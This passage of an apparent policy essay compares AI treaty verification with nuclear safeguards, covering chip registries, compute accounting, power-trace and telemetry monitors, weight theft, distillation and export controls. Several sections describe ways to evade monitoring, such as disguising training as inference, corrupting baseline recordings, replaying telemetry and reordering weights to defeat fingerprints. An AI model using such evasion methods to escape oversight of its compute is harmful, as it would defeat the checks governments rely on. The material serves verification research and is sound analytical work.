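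*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a hidden underwater site could support training on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Underground sites would be easier to maintain, and a government could pass off the digging as mining. In either case, suppliers may provide better clues than sensors. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes, data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and the suppliers' records could reveal an undeclared site. Investigators would also have reason to search if a chip registry showed 30,000 chips missing.

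A company could avoid building a large site by connecting 32 small ones, each with 1,000 chips and drawing about a megawatt. Developers have become better at training across separate sites, though slow connections between them may require more chips or more time. Rules aimed at large clusters would not cover such a network. They could also fail to cover larger sites, since the Pause Button plan's example limit of 10^20 FLOP per second equals about 100,000 H100s, three times as many as a 10^26 FLOP training run needs.

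A developer who rents chips needs no hidden site. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent. American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips in other countries, subject to sanctions lists and limits on what the chips are used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total available to China at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including rented Western chips. During a rented run, every chip would be in its registered place and pass a location check, so an agency would have to learn from the cloud company who the customer was and what the chips were running.

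### Can chips be kept from a determined state?

AI Frontiers argues that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as they can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. It says that smugglers already get advanced chips into China, and that the dominance of a few companies is temporary because Chinese firms have every incentive to catch up. Better algorithms also get more out of ordinary chips. If freely available models slightly behind the best are good enough for most businesses and armies, governments will have less reason to amass controlled chips.

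The supply chain is a partial answer to the critics. China has had money, expertise and a strong motive, yet after four years of controls on advanced chips it has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and a third of that was probably smuggled. Smugglers depend on the same few manufacturers as everyone else, so there would be less to smuggle if Nvidia and TSMC sold less to suspicious buyers. The critics have a stronger case about the long run, since secrecy did not stop uranium enrichment from spreading.

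Their argument, however, is mainly about withholding chips rather than counting them. If China joined an agreement, inspectors would add SMIC's factories to the sites they visit, as the IAEA did with new enrichment plants. If China stayed out, outsiders would have to estimate its production from wafer capacity and memory supplies. American analysts tried something similar with the enrichment plant at Lanzhou in 1964 and underestimated it.

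Refusing to sell chips can also make them harder to count, since a buyer who cannot get them legally has to get them secretly. "Chips for Peace", a plan that Hatz describes, would share the benefits of AI with participating countries and restrict essential inputs to the rest, much like Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. A country that accepted inspection would then have much less reason to smuggle chips. Chip sellers are in a strong position to make such an offer now, but they will lose that advantage if China begins exporting comparable chips without conditions.

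## Checking what counted chips were used for

A chip used for a forbidden training run is still there to be counted afterwards, unlike plutonium taken for a bomb. A register of chips can show how much computing a state could do, but inspectors need separate evidence of what the state used the chips for.

### A balance of computing time

Inspectors could restore some of the logic of accountancy by counting the work chips do instead of the chips themselves, an approach researchers call compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could verify how AI chips behave and let a data centre produce a receipt for every job it ran. If the receipts add up to all the work the chips could have done, and none is for a forbidden run, the chips had no time left for one.

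It is hard to know how much computation the chips could have done. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has a theoretical capacity of about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but real jobs might use 40 percent of that. Suppose the operator claims that its software reaches only 30 percent. The difference is 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 78 percent of Belfield's threshold of 10^26, and it would look like ordinary inefficiency. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists how to estimate the efficiency a cluster should reach as an unsolved research problem.

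Inspectors can re-measure plutonium after a camera fails. They cannot re-measure past computing time, so if a data centre's monitors fail for a week, they have only the operator's account of what the chips did that week.

### Baker's argument from nuclear verification

In 2023 Baker asked whether the nuclear record gave reason to think that inspectors could check large AI training runs. He compared agreements to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, American–Soviet limits on missiles, and nuclear test bans. In each group, the strongest widely used inspection system had no known major failures, although weaker earlier systems had missed serious violations, as in Iraq.

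Baker concluded that the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those arms controllers had already managed, provided that two preparations were made first. Researchers would have to find affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets or weakening security. Governments would have to start with a limited inspection system that they could quickly extend, as the United States and the Soviet Union had done by inspecting medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

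The argument was mostly about politics and cost, and it assumed the technical research would succeed. Researchers have since built prototypes, mostly for single chips. Governments have made less progress. In September 2026 the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* was still urging Australia to support voluntary trials of monitoring equipment in working data centres.

### Re-running parts of a training run

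Inspectors can check a declared training run using a "training transcript", an idea that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) credits to the researcher Yonadav Shavit. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights. It also records the data and code, and gives inspectors a hash of each file, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file. Later, the inspectors pick a segment of the run at random, load the snapshot from its start and repeat the calculation, which should produce the next snapshot.

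Inspectors who repeat a training run cannot expect an exact match. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that two honest runs from different random starting points end with different but equally valid weights, so repeating a whole run from scratch proves little. Starting from a saved snapshot of the model avoids most of this problem, but different chips still round numbers slightly differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol that tolerates such differences. The protocol repeats the work inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, so that customers can check a company's training without seeing its secret model. *DiFR* (2025) checks inference in a similar way, by recalculating a model's answers and testing whether any differences are small enough to come from rounding.

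How much of a run inspectors must repeat depends on the length of the segments. Suppose a developer has falsified 2 percent of a run. By the IAEA's sampling formula, if the record has 1,000 segments, inspectors would have to repeat 109 of them for a 90 percent chance of picking a false one. That is 11 percent of the run, or about 3,500 H100s for 90 days if the original used 32,000 for the same time. With 100,000 shorter segments, they would need to repeat only about 115, or 0.1 percent of the run, but the developer would have to store a hundred times as many snapshots.

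Re-running a declared job can confirm that it took place as described, but a secret job leaves no record to re-run. A developer might also design data and code to fool a partial check, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting such deception as another unsolved problem.

### Reading the power supply

Every calculation uses electricity, which a meter on the supply cable can measure without relying on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip trained or ran 17 openly available AI models, or did one of 25 things unrelated to AI, including idling. A classifier fitted to these traces distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for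 AI models that were not used to fit it. It recognized training mainly by a brief dip in power at each step, when the chip updates the model's weights and is mostly moving data rather than calculating.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained only on the other three, and it caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of them. The fourth disguise mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that adjusts only a small set of weights. The classifier caught between 48 and 88 percent of these cases, and adding a rule that looked for the power dip raised detection to at least 98 percent. But they wrote the rule for this disguise after seeing that it worked best, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the method would catch a new one.

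In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested the published classifiers on new recordings of an H200's supply current. One version labelled all of the chip's honest prompt processing as training. The other labelled most of it correctly but completely missed one hidden training run. Kimpson measured the current somewhat differently, which may partly explain these errors.

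Kimpson's own monitor learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so inspectors do not have to guess how an operator might cheat. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The monitor's weak point is that the operator could corrupt the recording of permitted work. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one hidden run entirely, with no sign that it had failed. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 monitored chips would also produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run should trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once, but Kimpson tested only one chip and a very small model.

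A single meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install. Chips that train a model together all calculate and then all exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still caught 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In a small experiment, the disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for the same result.

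However, Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre and simulated all the power traces. They also warn that some legitimate work, such as answering questions in large batches, may have a similar rhythm in its power use.

Power draw is a much poorer guide to how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers measured the energy that Nvidia A100 chips use per operation. Even with a fixed number format, it varied about twofold, mainly with the values that the chip was multiplying. An operator could therefore do its declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on secret work. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because secret work may use a faster number format.)

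If inspectors could also re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9 percent under the tightest restrictions. Metering and re-running therefore work far better together than separately. But if the same percentage applied to the data centre with 100,000 H100s, the operator could still hide about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP every 90 days, nearly half of a 10^26 FLOP run.

### Network links and built-in monitors

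Large training runs need constant, fast communication between many chips, whereas inference needs much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a cap on the speed of this communication promising, because existing technology could probably enforce it and it would be harder for operators to fake than some other measures. But developers are getting better at training over slow links, so the paper warns that even sites with hundreds or low thousands of chips might need further monitoring.

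A network tap would copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared job. When *Verifying International Agreements on AI* appeared in 2025, this was still mostly a proposal, and researchers had yet to develop suitable taps and the software to interpret the data. Monitoring traffic from outside the building is a poor substitute because, as *How to Catch a GPU* explains, the distinctive traffic of a training cluster stays on its internal network.

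A chip's built-in measurements can also indicate whether it is being used for training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these measurements, including temperature, power and memory use, once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip. In 1,404 runs, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest cases. The method needs no new equipment and reveals no code, data or weights.

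The operator's own software collects these readings, and it could replay old readings from an innocent job. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the chips have hardware to prevent this, which Kimpson, Baker and Graham say does not yet exist. Chips already have some security features, such as secure boot, which checks that a chip starts only with approved software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests building on these so that chips keep a reliable log of their work. But a state would then have to trust the foreign companies that made its chips, and operators might have to replace insecure chips.

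### When training looks like inference

Enforcing a rule against large training runs requires inspectors to tell training from running a model. Reinforcement learning makes this harder. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour what worked. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the compute. If it takes 80 percent of a 10^26 FLOP run, only 2 × 10^25 FLOP goes to changing the weights, and a monitor that recognises only that part will miss the rest. The developer can also generate the attempts on separate chips, whose power draw would look much like that of chips running a model for customers.

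Gargiulo and Kulp did not test reinforcement learning, and neither did Kimpson. Some of their disguises resembled it because they mixed real training with inference, and the monitors usually detected the training. But inspectors cannot tell from a weight update alone which of the surrounding inference belonged to the same run.

AI agents that do research mix training and inference even more. Within an hour, an agent might write code, train a small model, test it and query a larger one, all on the same chips. Inspectors could check only whether the chips' activity matches the declaration, as Kimpson's monitor does, rather than whether it is training. That would suit a company that serves one model to customers, but a research laboratory would have to declare and record every kind of experiment it runs. Kimpson did not test how well the method works with a long list of declared activities.

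An agency could instead reserve some chips for inference and check them strictly. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes that inspectors would have to account for more than 95 percent of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recalculate outputs precisely enough to leave almost no room for hidden messages. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

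### Keeping secrets from inspectors

AI companies fear industrial espionage, as West German firms did in the 1960s. INFCIRC/153 allows inspectors to check a secret process by measuring only what enters and leaves it, but this works badly for chips. Electricity goes into a data centre and heat comes out whatever the chips are doing, so inspectors need to know something about the process itself. Compute accounting would also have to cover a government's military work, because a state could otherwise hide any forbidden run in an exempt military data centre.

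The monitoring equipment could leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models, as well as users' text. A cruder instrument would reduce this risk. Their classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the number of readings by a factor of 256, and a site-wide meter that takes two readings a second would presumably reveal even less.

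Inspectors could also use equipment that does the checking itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes small "trusted clusters" of chips that both sides examine and guard. The developer would load its records, the cluster would re-run a random segment, and inspectors would learn only whether the result matched. The paper lists these clusters, too, among the things still to be built.

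The developer might reasonably worry that such a machine was secretly transmitting data, and the inspectors might worry that someone had rigged it to pass everything. Kimpson compares the recordings of permitted work to the templates used in checking nuclear warheads, where the hard part is proving that the template is genuine. An honest mistake could cause a "no", so inspectors would have to investigate and would probably ask to see some of what the machine was protecting.

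The Lowy Institute article suggests that countries without leading AI companies should supply the verifiers, because they have none to favour and less use for stolen methods. It proposes Australia, which hosts 21 monitoring facilities for the nuclear test ban treaty, but says China would be unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. Even a neutral inspector could sell secrets or lose them to hackers.

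AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* favours simpler methods. Inspectors would work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them, and examine the hardware and company data. Governments could start these inspections much sooner than they could build trusted clusters, but the inspections would expose far more secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also recommends interviews and protection for whistleblowers, though it notes that their success depends on how many people know of a violation and how well those people lie.

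*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., November 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. If engineers from both sides designed and tested the equipment together, each government would have less reason to suspect that the other had rigged it.

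## Model weights as the stock to be counted

A training run produces a file of model weights, which remains after the chips are reassigned to other work. If AI has an equivalent of enriched uranium, it is this file. Chips have many harmless uses, whereas a particular model's weights either can or cannot help someone break into a power company's network. An agency that could count weights would therefore track the danger much more directly than one that counted chips, although files are very hard to count.

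### A theft that leaves nothing missing

Suppose a company has one copy of a model and an intruder steals a duplicate. The company still has its own copy, so a material balance would show an opening stock of one file, no shipments and a closing stock of one file. The material unaccounted for (MUF) would be zero, no matter how many duplicates intruders took.

Inspectors would have the same trouble confirming that a model no longer exists. A government could delete a dangerous model in front of them and keep another copy on a drive in a safe. The drive would use no electricity and shed no particles that inspectors could detect.

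Meta lost control of its LLaMA models in 2023. In February it offered the weights to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta still had its own files, but it could not get the leaked copies back.

A model with 1 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte, so a thief could carry a copy on a portable drive.

| Connection speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
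|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the model. Two ordinary servers with eight chips each would leave some memory free for the calculations. If the thief rounds each weight to half a byte, which usually reduces quality a little, the file shrinks to 500 gigabytes and fits on one server. The thief can therefore run the model on 16 H100s, even though the developer might have needed 32,000 of them for 90 days to train it.

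### Fingerprints

An agency could still keep a register with the file hash of each model that developers declare. If inspectors later found a file with the same hash, they could be almost certain it was the same model. But anyone can change the hash by adding a tiny amount to one of the trillion weights, and the altered model will give practically the same answers.

Comparing the weights themselves is harder to evade, because a lightly altered copy still shares nearly all its numbers with the original. A determined cheat could reorder the units inside each layer of the model, along with their connections. This moves huge numbers of weights around the file without changing what the model calculates, so inspectors would have to undo the reordering before comparing. They would also need a copy of every registered model, and that collection would be a valuable target for thieves.

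People can sometimes recognise a leaked model by its behaviour. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of an old model, which the company had watermarked. Compression would have changed the hash, but people recognised the model anyway. They could do so only because the leaker had published it, which a spy agency would not do.

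Fingerprints work better when the holder wants to prove a match. A company could use a hash to show that the model it is selling is the one a government institute tested.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can acquire much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a legitimate customer who used the model heavily could also reach.

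Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made broader accusations in September 2026. According to their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), those three developers, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. Some requests went through resellers known as "transfer stations", which get round the American companies' regional restrictions and make customers harder to trace. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

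The advisory is better evidence that distillation happens than of how much it contributes. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download. The quantities in Anthropic's complaint are also small next to ordinary training data. Even at 5,000 tokens each, a generous estimate, 16 million exchanges would come to 80 billion tokens, about half a percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. But a small set of very good examples can matter a great deal late in training, so the low percentage does not show that distillation contributed little.

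A register of weights would not detect distillation, because the new model has different weights and may be a different size. Comparing the two files would probably show no relationship. The original developer has the best chance of noticing, and the NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, or that use far more than their subscriptions would suggest. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the data less valuable. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without knowing why.

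Published research spreads ability even more freely. DeepSeek described in a paper how it had trained R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, and other developers could use the method. AI Frontiers contrasts technical knowledge, which people can copy indefinitely, with the finite raw materials of nuclear technology. Nuclear suppliers tried to deal with copied plants by presuming that any similar plant was a copy. Nearly all leading language models share the same basic design, so the same presumption in AI would cover most of the industry.

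### Models that anyone can download

Many developers give their weights away. In late 2026 the best downloadable models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best American ones. They have become more widely used abroad since R1's release because they are cheap and improving, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Their users are hard to count. A website can count downloads but not later copies, and a company can run a downloaded model on its own servers without telling anyone.

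AsiaOne says American chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but that Chinese companies are finding ways to narrow the gap. Distillation may be one of them. In September 2026, American agencies alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 had been one of Anthropic's most powerful models that June.

Controlling weights can keep an ability out of general circulation only until downloadable models catch up. If those models stay six months behind, even perfect security at the leading companies would delay the spread of an ability by about six months. That might be long enough to repair software before criminals could use a new model to attack it. But a secret model loses most of its importance once anyone can download its equal, whereas plutonium that inspectors sealed in a store in the 1970s is still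 worth guarding today.

Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall them, so any check has to happen before release. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually decide whether to authorise the deployment of high-risk models, based on independent tests. If a model stays on the developer's own servers, regulators could still reverse their decision after deployment.

### Guarding the file

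The 2024 version of Belfield's plan also called for stricter protection of weights, measured on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A company at level 3 could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable states. No company had reached level 3 when Belfield wrote. Security has since improved, and in May 2025 Anthropic announced protections intended to stop sophisticated criminals, though not the most capable governments.

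Anthropic's measures included a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Suppose a company sends its customers a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, or 4 megabytes a second in total. At that rate, a thief using the whole connection would need almost three days to copy out a 1-terabyte file. A thief who used only 1 percent of the connection to avoid detection would need about 290 days, by which time the model might be out of date.

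Measuring outgoing data is the closest equivalent to material accountancy for model weights, but it works only if the company wants to prevent the loss. A government could order the company to hand over a drive containing the weights. Better security would protect weights as guards and locks protect a nuclear plant, but it would not replace IAEA inspectors, who check whether the state itself is diverting material.

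### American and Chinese export controls

The United States briefly had a rule on the export of model weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required licences to export the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best published one. The second exemption made sense because there is little point in licensing a file when a better one is freely available, but it also meant that each powerful open release could shrink the rule's coverage.

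Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework, arguing that the rules would burden American companies and harm relations with countries in the lower tiers.

A year later, on 12 June 2026, the same administration imposed a much blunter control when it suspended all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the company saw no way to comply without disabling both models for every customer. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

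Anthropic could withdraw the models because customers reached them through its service. The order relied on a strong chokepoint, since a single company could cut off users worldwide. It would not have cut off access to a model that people had already downloaded.

China's draft controls of 16 October 2026 have almost the opposite scope. They cover 23 AI technologies but do not restrict online access, according to Xie and Huang's report for China's state news agency, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). A foreign customer could keep using a restricted Chinese model through an app or website, but a company would need a licence to install the model on servers abroad. Small versions that run on a customer's own device would be exempt, although these also give foreign customers the weights.

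The draft would ban some exports outright, including technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

The controls would be much lighter for open releases and would not cover technology that is already public. For new open-source releases, Xie and Huang describe automatic licences that would let companies export almost as soon as they report. This would be a small burden, but it would let the government refuse licences later if its policy changed. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials had already talked to the companies that make the country's most advanced models about limiting foreign access to them.

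Companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the rules were final. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce asks for the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. These records would be useful for a sale to one foreign customer, but an open release goes to everybody, so it has no single recipient or destination to record. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account affiliated with state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October.

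### Few developers, many chips

The strongest argument for inspecting weights is that few companies can produce the most capable models. Belfield put the number at 5 to 10 and expected each to do one or two frontier training runs a year, so the register would gain at most 20 models a year. Inspectors could examine each one closely, test what it could do, and test it again after further training.

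Chips also limit what a thief can do with a stolen model. If one copy running on 16 H100s can serve 50 people at once, serving a million would take 20,000 copies and 320,000 chips. Anyone buying that many would struggle to hide them from a chip registry.

The first part of this case assumes that training remains extremely expensive. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training across scattered sites changed that. The places that might hold models also outnumber the developers. Cloud companies, testing institutes and customers with their own servers may all have copies, and a government can keep a model without being able to train one.

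The argument about chips fails for harms that do not require a large operation. A criminal gang looking for flaws in a bank's software might need only one or two servers, and inspectors would have little hope of finding 16 chips among the millions already sold. The argument would also fail against a major government that had enough chips of its own to run a stolen model for a whole army or intelligence service. Chips would still constrain a smaller state that wanted to run thousands of copies at once, but inspectors would have to go back to counting chips to enforce that limit.
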